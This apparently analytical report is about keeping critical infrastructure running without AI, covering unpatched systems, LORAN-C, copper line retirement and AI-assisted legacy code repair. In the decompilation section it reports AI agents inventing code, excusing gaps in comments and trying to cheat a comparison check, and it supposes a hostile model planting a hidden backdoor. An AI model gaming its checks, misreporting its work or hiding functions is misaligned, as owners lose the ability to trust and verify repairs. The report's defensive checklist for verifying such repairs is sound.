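Fixing flaws takes much longer than finding them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on its work with software makers, reported in May that open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had sent them. Many of those reports were recent, but Garrity found that after almost five months, Anthropic's public list showed only 202 fixes out of 26,153 findings of all kinds. Anthropic's dashboard put the number at 421, still under 2%. Those projects have maintainers to fix them, which an abandoned system does not.

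Mythos could also work backward from published fixes to create attacks. Carlini and colleagues say this used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks per flaw. In two of their examples, Mythos did it in less than a day for under $2,000. So each time a vendor fixes its current operating system, any older one that shares code with it is at greater risk.

Industrial equipment has the same problem, and finding its flaws doesn't require a restricted model. *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company Forescout used publicly available Claude models to examine ten network stacks, the software that lets devices communicate. They confirmed 99 flaws, 66 of them new, in software used in industrial and medical equipment. Using the models cost at most $2,300. Searching and checking took about 90 hours, compared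 with nine months for a similar manual study.

That comparison makes AI look somewhat better than it is. The 90 hours exclude the time spent building the tool, and Forescout had already studied seven of the ten stacks. About two-thirds of the distinct suspected flaws turned out to be false alarms or couldn't be confirmed. But an attacker who built such a tool could reuse it on every plant with the same devices.

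Even when a fix exists, a plant that can't stop may not install it. Another AI system took less than four hours to find four flaws in EPICS, software that controls particle accelerators and other large scientific machines. The flaws were between 14.5 and 31.5 years old. *AI uncovers decades-old vulnerabilities in EPICS software* (The IT Nerd, 2026) quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who says laboratories freeze their installations for years because an update means halting experiments. A waterworks has even less opportunity than a laboratory to stop for an update.

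Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because developers will use it to remove flaws from new code before releasing it. That is plausible for maintained software. Old software that gets fixes but no new features could even have an advantage, since each fix removes a flaw and little new code adds others. Long-term Windows and CIP's kernels come close to this pattern. A strictly frozen system gets none of the benefit unless its owner has the source code and someone, perhaps with AI's help, to write the fixes.

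### What isolation can fix

An owner who can't patch a computer can make it harder to reach. Lee (2026), in *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities*, recommends taking advantage of the predictability of industrial equipment. The water works' controller might communicate with only two other machines, so the network can block everything else. A firewall in front of the controller can also inspect the permitted traffic and block known attacks. The advice is sensible, though Lee's employer, Cisco, sells firewalls.

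The NHS audit found that trusts with properly managed internet firewalls would have been protected from WannaCry whether or not they had patched their computers. But a firewall also needs fixes and up-to-date descriptions of attacks, and some vendors use machine learning in theirs. An owner who uses a firewall to protect a controller that no longer gets updates has moved the obsolescence problem to a newer device, and may have brought AI back into a system meant to exclude it.

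Disconnecting the controller completely, known as an air gap, avoids the need for a firewall. Lee warns that air gaps rarely last, because staff and contractors set up temporary connections to save time and then leave them in place. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that someone does this at a given pumping station. Over 30 years, the chance that it happens at least once is

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%.

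With 20 stations, it is almost certain to happen at one of them. Regular inspections would shorten the time each connection stays open, even if they couldn't prevent every one.

Isolation also doesn't fix the flaw, so an attacker could still get in through an engineer's infected laptop, or through insiders and tampered parts, which also threatened the Air Force's floppy-disk network. This is a good reason to adopt Steffenson's proposal as well and make it impossible for any digital command to cause the worst physical damage.

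### Do small programs escape the problem?

Shorter programs tend to have fewer flaws. If code contained one exploitable flaw per 10,000 lines on average, a 300-line program that stops an overheating pump would have about a 3% chance of containing one, while an operating system with 10 million lines would contain about a thousand. The real rate varies a lot, but a program that one engineer can read in an afternoon is easier to trust than an operating system.

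But the pump program runs on a controller with its own operating software and often a network stack, which is where Forescout found the flaws. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reports on tests in which Claude helped develop attack strategies against controllers of a kind that water utilities use. Keeping the pump program short is useful only if the software underneath is also small or if nobody can reach that software.

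A stronger safeguard is a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed one for seL4, an operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of code. A flaw that the proof rules out will not turn up later, however capable AI models become, so proven software is unusually well suited to a strict freeze.

But a proof depends on its assumptions. The original seL4 proof assumed that the processor worked correctly, and in 2018 researchers announced Meltdown and Spectre, design flaws that let programs on many common processors read data they should not have access to. Partial protections can fail in a similar way. Mythos found a flaw in a program written in a language designed to prevent memory errors, in one of the few places where the programmers had to bypass that protection.

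Proofs are also of little use for existing equipment. Few old controllers come with one, and the owner may not have the source code needed to write one. A new non-AI tier could use software with such proofs from the start, with no network connection where possible. For a job as simple as starting a pump, a relay is better still because it has no software.

### AI that arrives with an update

Updates that fix security holes can also add AI software. Microsoft added Copilot, an AI assistant, to Windows 11 through an update in September 2023. Two months later it announced that it would add Copilot to Windows 10, which had less than two years of ordinary support left. Copilot's main models run in Microsoft's data centers, so it would be useless on an isolated PC, but the owner of a non-AI tier would still want to remove it.

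A replacement PC can come with AI that runs without an internet connection. In 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, which regularly saves images of the screen and uses models on the PC to make them searchable. After security researchers objected, Microsoft delayed the feature and made it optional. Recall needs a PC with a special AI chip, so an update wouldn't add it to the water works' old machine, but the replacement might include it.

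Business customers can remove or block these features, at least for now, using settings Microsoft gives administrators. They would have to check after each major update that the settings still worked. The long-term editions are safer because they get no new features, but customers may have to accept several years' worth at once when they move to the next edition. Refusing all updates would keep AI out but leave every newly discovered security hole unpatched.

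Linux gives the owner more control, since anyone can build a kernel from source code and leave out unwanted parts. The Civil Infrastructure Platform (CIP) doesn't make its kernels specifically for AI-free systems, and in 2019 the Linux Foundation promoted one of them for uses that included machine learning. The kernel only makes such uses possible, and the owner decides what to install. But CIP is preparing to use AI to help review its fixes. An owner who wants AI-free maintenance tools too would have to reject those fixes or pay people to check them again.

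Buyers of industrial controllers have mostly been able to refuse AI by not ordering it. In 2018 Siemens introduced an add-on module that runs neural networks beside its S7-1500 controllers, and Rockwell Automation has sold a machine-learning module for its own controllers. Both companies' controllers work without these modules. Siemens also sells an AI assistant that helps engineers write controller programs. A utility can do without the assistant too, although its contractors might use it unless their contract forbids it.

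Avoiding AI will be harder if manufacturers build models into their standard controllers, as some already do, according to the American and Australian guidance. A town that buys 20 controllers can ask for a version without AI, but it can't make a large manufacturer keep producing one. Several hundred towns buying together might persuade a smaller manufacturer to do so. Until that happens, the surest way to avoid AI is to buy spare controllers while versions without it are still on sale, and to store their software and installation tools with them.

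## LORAN-C and copper telephone lines: old networks shut down by their owners

The owner of a water works can store spare controllers, but not a telephone network or a navigation signal. Those systems belong to someone else, who can shut them down while they still work. In 2010 the United States shut down LORAN-C, a radio navigation system that could have backed up GPS, and telephone companies are now shutting down their copper lines.

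### How LORAN-C found a ship

The US Coast Guard set up LORAN-C in 1957. Transmitters on land sent pulses at known times, and a receiver on a ship or aircraft measured the differences in when they arrived. Radio waves travel about 300 meters in a millionth of a second, so if one station's pulse arrived 100 millionths of a second before another's, after allowing for when each was sent, the ship was about 30 kilometers closer to the first station. All the points with that difference form a hyperbola. A third station gave a second curve, and the ship was where the two crossed.

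GPS also uses the arrival times of radio signals, but its signals come from satellites and are so faint at the ground that a small transmitter can drown them out. LORAN-C's signals were far stronger and much lower in frequency, so a fault or attack that stopped GPS would probably have left LORAN-C working. Geer recommends this kind of backup.

LORAN-C was much less accurate than GPS, but an upgrade called eLoran largely fixed that by adding better clocks and correction messages. *Independent Assessment Team (IAT) Summary of Initial Findings on eLoran* (Parkinson, Doherty and colleagues, 2009) reports a test in Boston Harbor in which 95% of positions were accurate to within about 16 meters. eLoran can also deliver the time to within 50 billionths of a second. Telephone networks and power grids need precise time to keep their equipment synchronized, and many get it from GPS.

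An accident in San Diego showed how many services depend on GPS. Navy technicians unknowingly jammed GPS with a test signal for about three hours one afternoon. According to Parkinson and colleagues, the jamming shut down the system that ships use to avoid collisions, two cell phone base stations and a pager network for emergency crews. It also degraded about 150 other base stations.

### Closed before anyone decided whether it was needed

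LORAN-C was under threat for decades. In 1981 GAO cautioned against investing more in it, predicting that GPS would make it unnecessary by the early 1990s. Congress still spent $159 million on the eLoran upgrade between 1997 and 2006. By then it was about 70% complete, including all 18 transmitters in the lower 48 states and two of the six in Alaska.

In 2006 the Department of Transportation asked a team of experts whether to continue LORAN. The team's chairman, Bradford Parkinson, was the first chief architect of GPS and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its weaknesses. The team unanimously recommended finishing eLoran and keeping it for 20 years as the national backup to GPS. The government adopted that policy in 2007 and announced it in February 2008.

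In 2009 a new administration declared LORAN-C obsolete. According to Inside GNSS's *FY 2010 Budget Outline Proposes to End Loran*, closing it would save $36 million in 2010 and $190 million over five years. Congress allowed this if the Coast Guard certified that the closure would not make navigation at sea less safe and the Department of Homeland Security certified that the country did not need the system as a backup for GPS. Both did, and the main broadcasts stopped on February 8, 2010.

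The U.S. Coast Guard's official notice, *Terminate Long Range Aids to Navigation (Loran-C) Signal* (2010), gave the owner's reasons for the shutdown. Few people still used LORAN-C, the armed forces no longer needed it, and it was not designed as a backup for GPS. Ships and aircraft had other aids, and anyone who needed precise time could use a good local clock. But the notice also said that the government would go on studying whether critical infrastructure needed a single national backup, so it closed the leading candidate before finishing the study. Inside GNSS's *USCG Publishes Loran-C Termination; DHS Says Not Needed for GPS Backup* reports Senator Susan Collins's objection that this ignored the law.

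The claim about local clocks was weak. Parkinson and colleagues found that the clocks in phone networks could keep good enough time without GPS for a few seconds to a few hours, and often performed poorly. The Coast Guard was right that LORAN-C had few users, but the government was partly responsible. Manufacturers had moved to GPS by the early 1990s, and LORAN-C receivers were almost impossible to find, even used. The team expected nobody to make or buy new ones until the government committed to the system for at least 15 years. It warned that leaving the question open would have the same effect as closing the system. A non-AI tier could lose its suppliers in the same way if its owner repeatedly announced reviews of whether to keep it.

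The Coast Guard had 283 people working on LORAN-C, and it no longer needed their skills. In April 2010 it blew up the 1,350-foot tower at Port Clarence in Alaska. Congress later restricted further dismantling in a law signed in December 2014, but replaced that law just over a year later, according to *LORAN-C Infrastructure & E-LORAN*, an official history of the legislation. By 2024 the Coast Guard was preparing to dispose of the remaining sites. RNTF (2024), a foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS, reports that the government asked whether any company would offer eLoran to paying customers without federal money.

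### Three attempts to bring it back

In December 2018 the United States passed a law requiring the secretary of transportation to set up a land-based backup for the timing part of GPS, "subject to the availability of appropriations". RNTF's *DOT must establish a terrestrial backup for GPS* (2026) reports that no administration has asked for the money, and that Congress has paid only for studies and trials. RNTF also believes that every president's budget since then has asked Congress to repeal the law. Congress has since removed the words "land-based", as the current U.S. Code shows, so a system that isn't land-based could now satisfy the law.

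The options were still under debate in June 2026, when a House subcommittee held a hearing on them. Graves, who chairs the House transportation committee, has urged the department to let a private company build eLoran using the government's radio frequencies. In October, according to RNTF's *GPS Backup at Home* (2026), a senior Pentagon official said that a program to protect domestic bases would include "ground-based GPS", but he gave no details. The US military also has three eLoran transmitters on the air in the northwest.

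Britain kept its one LORAN-C transmitter running after the European network it belonged to closed at the end of 2015. In *Lord Vallance speech at Royal Institute of Navigation* (Vallance, 2025), the science minister announced £71 million to begin work on a national eLoran system that should cover the country by 2030. Britain plans to have six transmitters in total.

The first part of the service is already running late. In January 2025, GPS World's *UK leading the West in PNT with clocks, eLoran and quantum research* (2025) reported that the first new tower was due to start operating by January 2027. Four months later, a notice to suppliers, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *eLoran Programme* (2025), gave April 2027 as the start of the building contract and early 2028 for the first service. The government justifies the spending with an estimate that losing satellite navigation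 for 24 hours could cost the economy £1.4 billion, about twenty times the £71 million. However, the £71 million won't cover the system's whole life.

South Korea never closed its network. According to RNTF, American forces installed the Korean LORAN-C system in 1979 and handed it over in 1989, and the Koreans have maintained it ever since. North Korea's jamming of GPS gave them a strong reason to keep it. Taipei Times (2016) reported that South Korea was about to award a 15 billion won ($13 million) contract for eLoran technology. The upgraded system has three stations and began its first service in 2023.

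RNTF's *GPS Backup* (2026) cites a South Korean politician who counted 78 days of jamming in 2024 and 248 in 2025. On December 1, 2026, the oceans ministry announced plans for three more stations. The report of the announcement gave no sites, schedule or budget. Ships will also need receivers.

### Would it have been cheaper to keep?

LORAN-C can be used to test Geer's claim that old mechanisms are cheap to keep and unaffordable to rebuild. Parkinson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2006, contrasting the system's "high cost to re-establish" with its "low cost to retain". They did not estimate the cost of re-establishing it, but their other figures allow a rough comparison.

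Suppose the United States had kept all 24 stations from 2010 to 2026. Finishing the upgrades would have cost $83 million. Running the stations with fewer staff would have cost $20 million a year, and overdue repairs another $15 million a year. The total is

83 + 16 × (20 + 15) = $643 million.

Now suppose it closed the stations for $146 million, the Coast Guard's estimate, and rebuilt them in 2026. The team priced new stations at $15 million each, so the total is

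146 + 24 × 15 = $506 million.

On these figures, closing the network and rebuilding it later would have been cheaper than keeping it. Keeping it would have been cheaper only if a new station cost more than about $21 million, and a recent estimate by Kelleher suggests that it might. Expanding South Korea's network from three stations to eight would cost about $200 million, or $40 million a station, which is roughly $25 million in the 2006 prices the team used.

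The overdue repairs matter just as much. They add $240 million to the cost of keeping the stations, which would otherwise have been $403 million. About 85% of the backlog was in Alaska, where the Coast Guard had to maintain buildings, runways and fuel depots. The team thought moving two Alaskan transmitters might avoid the largest bills.

None of this supports Geer's claim that rebuilding is unaffordable. A House committee report suggested $200 million for a new American system, according to RNTF's *Congress Report Suggests $200M for eLoran System*, and governments routinely raise such sums. The team expected a complete American eLoran system to take less than three years. Geer was right that a closed mechanism is hard to bring back, but the obstacle here was getting anyone to decide and pay. Sixteen years after the closure, the United States still has no national service, while South Korea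 has one because it kept its stations.

### Why copper lines were useful

A traditional telephone exchange supplies about 50 volts to each copper line. The power comes from batteries at the exchange, usually with a generator to recharge them, so a plain corded phone works during a blackout. The same lines can carry simple signals for other equipment. Burglar and fire alarms use them to call a monitoring center, and elevators use them to connect trapped passengers to a rescuer. Telecare devices, such as the pendants that elderly people press after a fall, also use them to call for help.

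Electric utilities rent copper circuits to carry readings from remote substations, send commands to them, and protect power lines. When lightning strikes a line, relays at its two ends compare measurements and open the breakers within a fraction of a second, before the fault damages equipment. Some older relays do this by passing a current directly through the telephone company's copper wires. Fiber can't carry that current, so when the telephone company retires the copper, the utility also has to replace or convert working relays.

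A digital phone line usually runs through a router or another box that needs power from the building. It also depends on equipment along the route, and each piece needs its own backup power. This can create a circular dependency for a utility, because its crews need to communicate to restore electricity over a network that needs electricity to work.

### Britain's switch-off

Britain's telephone companies, not the government, decided to close the old network. BT, the largest, announced in 2017 that it would close its network by the end of 2025, then postponed the date to January 31, 2027. Some of the copper will remain for a while to carry broadband, but without the power from the exchange that kept phones working. The industry had years of notice, but BT promises individual customers only about four weeks' warning before it moves them off the old network.

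Blackouts exposed the first serious problem with the switch. Storm Arwen cut power to about a million homes in November 2021, and some went without it for more than a week. After that storm and others the following February, BT paused the switch for homes and admitted that it had underestimated the disruption. Ofcom, the communications regulator, requires companies to give customers who depend on their landline a way to call emergency services for at least one hour during a power cut. That covers most short faults, but after Arwen a one-hour battery would have been little help to people without a generator or working mobile coverage.

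In late 2023, after serious incidents in which telecare pendants also failed to work on the new lines, the government got the main companies to stop moving vulnerable customers without first checking their devices. In December 2025 Ofcom fined Virgin Media £23.8 million for cutting off telecare customers who did not respond to its messages about the switch, which left their alarms unable to call for help. Sending more letters would not have been enough, because these customers were among the least likely to read them.

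### Copper retirement in the United States

American telephone companies also decide for themselves when to retire copper. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the national regulator, must approve the end of a telephone service, but replacing copper with another technology may require only notice. In 2015 the FCC told companies to notify affected customers directly, but it dropped that requirement in 2017 and has since loosened the rules further. States can also object. In 2024 California refused to release AT&T from its duty to offer basic phone service to anyone in its territory who wanted it. AT&T still plans to retire its copper lines in most of the country by the end of 2029.

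After Hurricane Sandy destroyed copper telephone lines on Fire Island, New York, in 2012, Verizon offered residents a wireless service called Voice Link as a replacement. It carried ordinary calls but did not work with many alarms, medical alert devices and card readers. After residents and state officials objected, Verizon installed fiber. The residents succeeded partly because they all noticed the problem at the same time. A utility that rents one circuit at each of many substations might learn of shutdowns one notice at a time.

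The FCC required companies to offer home customers 24 hours of backup power, but the customers had to pay for it, and the rule was written to expire in September 2025. A fiber or wireless line can work well in a blackout if someone installs large enough batteries at every point and maintains them. The telephone company did this at the exchange for copper lines, but customers now have to do much of the work themselves.

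The cost of replacing a utility's circuits depends mainly on distance. A cellular modem may cost only a few hundred dollars, but it puts the substation on another company's network, and cell towers often have only a few hours of battery power. New fiber can cost tens of thousands of dollars a mile. At $50,000 a mile, a utility with 50 substations, each 5 miles from the nearest fiber, would pay $12.5 million before buying any relays. Private radio is often cheaper and leaves the utility in control of the network, but it needs suitable frequencies and people to maintain it. In Britain, electricity companies were already replacing BT circuits in the 2010s, and the energy regulator let them recover the cost from customers.

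### The telephone companies' case

Most of a telephone network's costs stay the same when customers leave. If a network costs $100 million a year to run, a million customers would each have to pay $100 a year to cover it, but if only 50,000 remained, each would have to pay $2,000. AT&T told investors in 2024 that its old network cost about $6 billion a year.

The equipment is also failing. Many British exchanges date from the 1980s, and BT has trouble finding parts and engineers for them. Water gets into old cables, and thieves steal the copper. American communications companies counted nearly 6,000 thefts and acts of vandalism against their networks in the second half of 2024. The April 2025 outage at Newark also started with a copper wire. A utility that kept its copper circuits would have an increasingly unreliable backup and might be the only customer left paying for it.

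Keeping copper telephone lines for everyone is hard to justify on these grounds. But the companies have a much weaker case for giving short notice, or for cutting off alarms before anyone has tested the replacement.

### Paying for a network that many people need a little

The owners of LORAN-C and copper telephone lines paid the whole cost of keeping them, while the benefit in an emergency was spread across people who paid little or nothing. Parkinson and colleagues found that no single group of users could justify keeping eLoran for itself, although all of them together could. They listed about 1.8 million receivers that ships, trucks, emergency crews and telephone networks might one day use. An operating cost of $20 million a year comes to about $11 per receiver, but nobody collected that money from users, and one agency would have had to pay the full amount from its budget.

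The owner of a non-AI tier should therefore find out who owns each network it depends on and what that company has promised. A contract could require five years' notice and a period in which the old and new lines both operate. A small town probably can't get such terms from a national telephone company, but a large group of utilities might. Alternatively, a utility can own its radios or cables. It would still have to replace them when they wear out, but it could choose the date.

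The water works may be able to provide its most basic service without a communications link. A float switch in a tower several miles from the pump needs a wire or a radio to send its signal. The pressure in the main at the pump falls as the tower empties, by about 4.3 pounds per square inch for every 10 feet the water level drops, so a pressure switch beside the pump can start it when the level is low. The pressure switch is less precise than the float, because heavy water use and the pump itself also change the pressure, but it does not depend on anyone else's network.

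## Using AI to maintain systems that contain none

A utility that has spare controllers, radios and cables can still run out of people who understand its software. In 2025 GAO identified the 11 old computer systems that US federal agencies most needed to modernize, and eight of them used outdated programming languages. Both of the Treasury Department's systems on the list use COBOL, a business language from 1959, and assembly, in which programmers write a processor's instructions one at a time. Fewer and fewer people have the skills to support these systems.

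AI models can now do much of these people's work. But an owner who uses them to repair a non-AI tier needs a way to check the repairs without AI, and staff who can maintain the system once the AI is gone.

### Recovering lost source code

Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler turns it into the instructions a processor runs. The owner of an old system may have only the instructions. Decompilation works backward from those instructions to readable source code.

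Much of the recent progress has come from people who reverse-engineer video games. Volunteers used to need years to decompile one moderately large game. On October 15, 2026, decomp.dev, a website where they shared their work, announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community, as Koebler reports in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026).

TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains why decompilation suits AI. Hobbyists aim for source code that reproduces the original program byte for byte when built with the original compiler and settings. An AI agent can keep comparing its attempts with the original for hours without a person grading them. The article adds that many recent successes rest on five or six years of volunteers' work, which AI is finishing.

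*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes a project without such a check, in which three AI agents rewrote the code of a 2009 shooting game while a fourth reviewed it. After a month they had covered about 80% of the game, and it could start and load its maps. The code was very readable but wrong. The agents had invented some logic and removed other parts, and the reviewing agent had accepted the excuses they wrote in their comments.

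Heumann then added an automatic comparison with the original. According to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*, the agents at first tried to cheat the comparison. After three months, 99% of the game's functions were present and 83% matched the original exactly.

AI can also work out what a program does without rebuilding all of it. On SRE-Bench, a test of this skill, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the problems with one attempt and 99.2% within four, according to Popular AI's *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. But a utility would benefit from the extra attempts only if it could tell which answer was right.

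### Translating and explaining old programs

A translation into a newer language can't match the original byte for byte, so engineers have to compare what the two programs do. In October 2026 OpenAI published tests of its models on COBOL, and the newest models passed most of them. Smith (2026), in *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test*, points out that a team also has to preserve the business rules, the exact arithmetic and the program's behavior in daily use. For example, if a COBOL program copies the number 1,250 into a field with room for three digits, the field holds 250, and other parts of the system may depend on that.

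*SEDCoT* (2026) describes a way to find such differences. An ordinary analysis technique generates inputs that send the COBOL program down different paths, and a language model adds more tests. When the original and the translation give different results, the system shrinks the input to a small example and uses it to correct the translation.

Explanations of code are harder to check than translations of it because an explanation can't be run. *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (2026) proposes combining several automatic scores to decide which AI-written descriptions of COBOL code an expert should review. That would help an agency with a few overworked experts, but not an owner with no experts left to do the review.

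### Trials on working systems

Some of this work has moved beyond games and tests. Mistral's *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* describes how the French AI company helped a European energy operator move 40,000 lines of Fortran 77, an old scientific language, into C++. The program, which simulates an underground reservoir, had no tests or central documentation. Mistral built a program to check that the old and new versions produced the same numbers. AI agents documented the code, and people supervised the translation.

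In Croatia, the public company APIS IT used an IBM assistant called Bob to document government computer jobs from the early 1990s. IBM's *Unravelling the past, rebuilding the future, with Bob* (2026) reports that operators verified the documents as 100% accurate. IBM sells the assistant, so it had a strong incentive to choose a flattering case. But the timing was sensible, because the operators could check the documents only while they still knew how the jobs worked.

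Neither of these systems controls a machine. If the reservoir simulator is wrong, engineers get a bad forecast and can run it again, but a pump controller has to respond correctly at the right moment. The project at Canada's Bruce A nuclear plant is closer to what a tier would need. Engineers there replayed recorded signals to test a replacement for the refuelling machines' protective software. That project began in 2012, before AI could do this kind of work.

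### What a comparison misses

Timing errors are easy to miss. Suppose the old controller switches on a pump's relay, waits a tenth of a second and checks that the relay has closed. The relay takes a twentieth of a second to close. A faster controller that checks after a hundredth of a second will find the relay still open and report a failed pump. A test that feeds the same list of readings to both programs, with no relay attached, won't reveal the problem.

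An old program can also have hidden requirements. If the old controller's memory always happened to contain zeros when the power came on, the programmer might never have written a line to clear it. On new hardware, a leftover value could start the pump after a power cut.

Rare conditions may not appear in the test. If ten different emergencies each happen once in ten years on average, a year of recorded signals will contain about one of them. Some faults depend only on how long the equipment has been running. If a controller counts milliseconds in a 32-bit number, the count overflows after 49.7 days, so a month-long test beside the old controller would end before the fault appeared.

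Even a replacement that matches the original in every comparison keeps the original's mistakes, as an emulator does. Automated tools aren't much help in finding these. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that a program that breaks an unstated rule about how it should work rarely triggers the failures those tools detect. For example, a program can run a pump against a closed valve without crashing.

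### Proofs about old programs

Testing every possibility is impractical even for a small controller. Six on/off inputs have only 64 combinations, but a program with timers also responds to what happened earlier. Over ten successive readings there are

64¹⁰ = 2⁶⁰

possible sequences, more than a billion billion. A mathematical proof can cover all of them at once.

Such proofs used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries in a project with Theorem. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program generated inputs and watch for crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes how the team turned 239 of these tests into mathematical statements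 that the program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes. The work took a few weeks, with Claude writing the proofs and the core of a proof system called Rocq checking them.

The proofs apply to the compiled instructions, which are often all that the owner of an old controller has. They also remove the need to trust the compiler. But they depend on an exact mathematical description of the processor. These proofs use one for a modern design called RISC-V, and someone would have to write another for the old controller's chip. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a similar proof for a program on x86, the processor family used in most PCs. A proof for x86 could be more useful for the computer in the control room.

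The guarantee also doesn't cover bugs caused by several tasks running at once, separately loaded libraries or misbehaving hardware, according to OpenNET (2026), a Russian software news site. And a controller program could run without crashing but never start the pump. To prove that a program does its job, someone has to state the job exactly. Claude did this kind of proof for compression code in Linux, which has a published standard to follow. But the rules for a town's pumps may exist only in the old program and in the operators' heads.

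### Can the owner trust the repair?

An AI tool could introduce a flaw by mistake. It could also insert a hidden function, either because someone had tampered with the tool or because the model itself was hostile. Ordinary testing is very unlikely to find a deliberately hidden function. If only one particular 64-bit message triggers it, trying every possible message at a million a second would take about 585,000 years. The source code might not reveal it either. In 1984 the programmer Ken Thompson showed that a compiler could secretly add a backdoor to the programs it built.

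Exact recovery largely avoids this danger. If the recovered source code rebuilds into the original program byte for byte, using a compiler the owner already had, the AI can't have added anything to the program. Misleading names or comments could still cause the next engineer to make a bad change. The protection ends when the owner changes the program or moves it to a different processor.

For new code, a proof checker offers some of the same protection. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense, because the checker is a small, verified program that rejects any invalid proof. This is a strong answer to doubts about the proof, but the AI may also have written the statement being proved. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe an AI system that had to formalize a false claim: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer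 is 45). The system made x a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. Similarly, a proof that a pump never overheats would be worthless if it assumed that the tower was both full and empty.

Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells expertise in writing such statements, but they also cite independent tests. In one, leading models wrote descriptions of real software that were almost always grammatically correct but scored only about 46% on matching what the software did.

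People therefore have to review the statement, but they can usually skip the proof, which may be too long to read. OpenNET reports that Claude's proofs ran to about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. Reading that much at 200 lines an hour would take 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work, while a page of requirements takes an hour. Human review works much better for simple systems such as the 300-line pump program, but the reviewer also needs to compare the program with the original, since Heumann's code was readable but wrong.

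The owner could also have two teams write the program separately from the same requirements, then compare the results. This guards against a flaw in one tool, but not against a mistake in the requirements. Two AI models may also make the same errors, so for a program as short as the pump controller's, it is better for a person to write the second version without AI.

### Using AI once and then withdrawing it

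These checks don't keep the staff competent. If AI handles every repair, technicians have no reason to learn the system, and their skills will fade as operators' manual skills do under automation. The end of decomp.dev is a small warning, since AI is finishing game decompilations using volunteers' earlier work while driving some of them away. Those volunteers worked for fun, though, whereas a utility can pay its technicians to keep learning.

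Operators can limit their dependence on AI by using it to produce tools and documents that work without it. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how the security company Trail of Bits spent six months using AI agents to build tools for an obscure system with its own assembly language. The tools included a program that searches code for mistakes, a decompiler, and a mathematical model that led to 95 machine-checked proofs. A waterworks could commission similar tools and a manual for its old controllers and store them offline.

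This suits a strict freeze best, because the manual stays correct as long as the system doesn't change. Under a functional freeze, the owner will need new programs when the next controller becomes obsolete, perhaps in twenty years. The owner will then have to trust the AI of that time or have people who can do the work themselves.

### Replacing a pump controller's program

Suppose a water utility has a 25-year-old controller that its maker no longer supports. The contractor who wrote the controller's 300-line program has gone out of business, and nobody has the source code. The utility has bought a new controller that contains no learned model, and it wants to use AI to help write the new controller's program.

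| Step | What AI may do | What people must check without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the old program | Nothing | Two separate copies are identical |
| Recover its rules | Write readable code and an explanation | The code rebuilds into the original bytes |
| List the requirements | Suggest some | An engineer and an operator agree on each one |
| Write the new program | Write the code and perhaps a proof | An engineer reads the code, and an offline checker tests any proof |
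| Compare the programs | Suggest difficult tests | An ordinary program runs the tests on both |
| Install the controller | Nothing | Technicians test it with the real relay and pump |
| Hand over | Draft the manual | A technician makes a change using only the manual |

The byte-for-byte check needs the original programming software. If that software is gone, engineers will have to compare how the programs behave instead. The comparison program should run on a computer that the AI can't change, because Heumann's agents tried to cheat their comparison program.

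The requirements should include limits that may not be explicit in the old program, such as "the pump must not start by itself after a power cut". For a program this short, a small utility could skip the proof and have two engineers read the code separately. It should spend the money saved on tests with real equipment, in which technicians cut the power, disconnect the float and jam the relay. The old and new controllers should then run side by side for at least two months, long enough to reach the 49.7-day limit.

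The newest technician should do the final check. Working only from the manual, the technician would change the level at which the pump starts, install the program on a spare controller and restore the old setting. If the technician needs the AI's help, the utility should rewrite the manual and repeat the check before it gets rid of the old controller.

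## How the cases compare and what a non-AI tier would cost

The old systems described so far differ in age and purpose, but their fate depended on the same four things: who could change the design, how many copies or owners shared the parts, how often anyone used the system, and whether its budget was safe. The table compares eleven of these systems.

| Case | Age | What stayed the same | Who controls the design | Pooled demand | Regular use | Protected funding | What gave out first |
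|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | 56 years | Job and silos | Air Force | One large fleet | On alert, few launches | Largely | Missiles to test |
| Nuclear plants' analog cards | Often over 35 years | Card functions | Makers, many now gone | Yes, across plants | Constant | Electricity sales | Makers and analog engineers |
| Darlington's control software | About 35 years | Software | Plant owner | Little | Constant | Electricity sales | Boards around the computer |
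| Fogbank | Restarted after a gap | Written process | NNSA | None | None during the gap | No | Undocumented knowledge |
| Ukraine's manual controls | Over 20 years at the attack | Hand-operated breakers | Power companies | Unclear | Some | Unclear | Staff time |
| US air traffic control | Up to 60 years or more | Much of the equipment | FAA and contractors | One national owner | Constant | No | Spares, staff and data lines |
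| New York's relays | About 90 years | Relays and their logic | MTA | 339,000 relays | Constant | No | Wiring and upkeep |
| San Francisco's train control | 28 years | Nearly everything | Vendor | None | Daily | No | Parts and programmers |
| The Navy's Windows XP | 14 years at the 2015 contract | Operating system | Microsoft | Yes, but shrinking | Constant | Short contract | Security fixes |
| LORAN-C | 53 years at closure | Signal | Coast Guard | Few users | Constant signal, few receivers | No | Owner's support |
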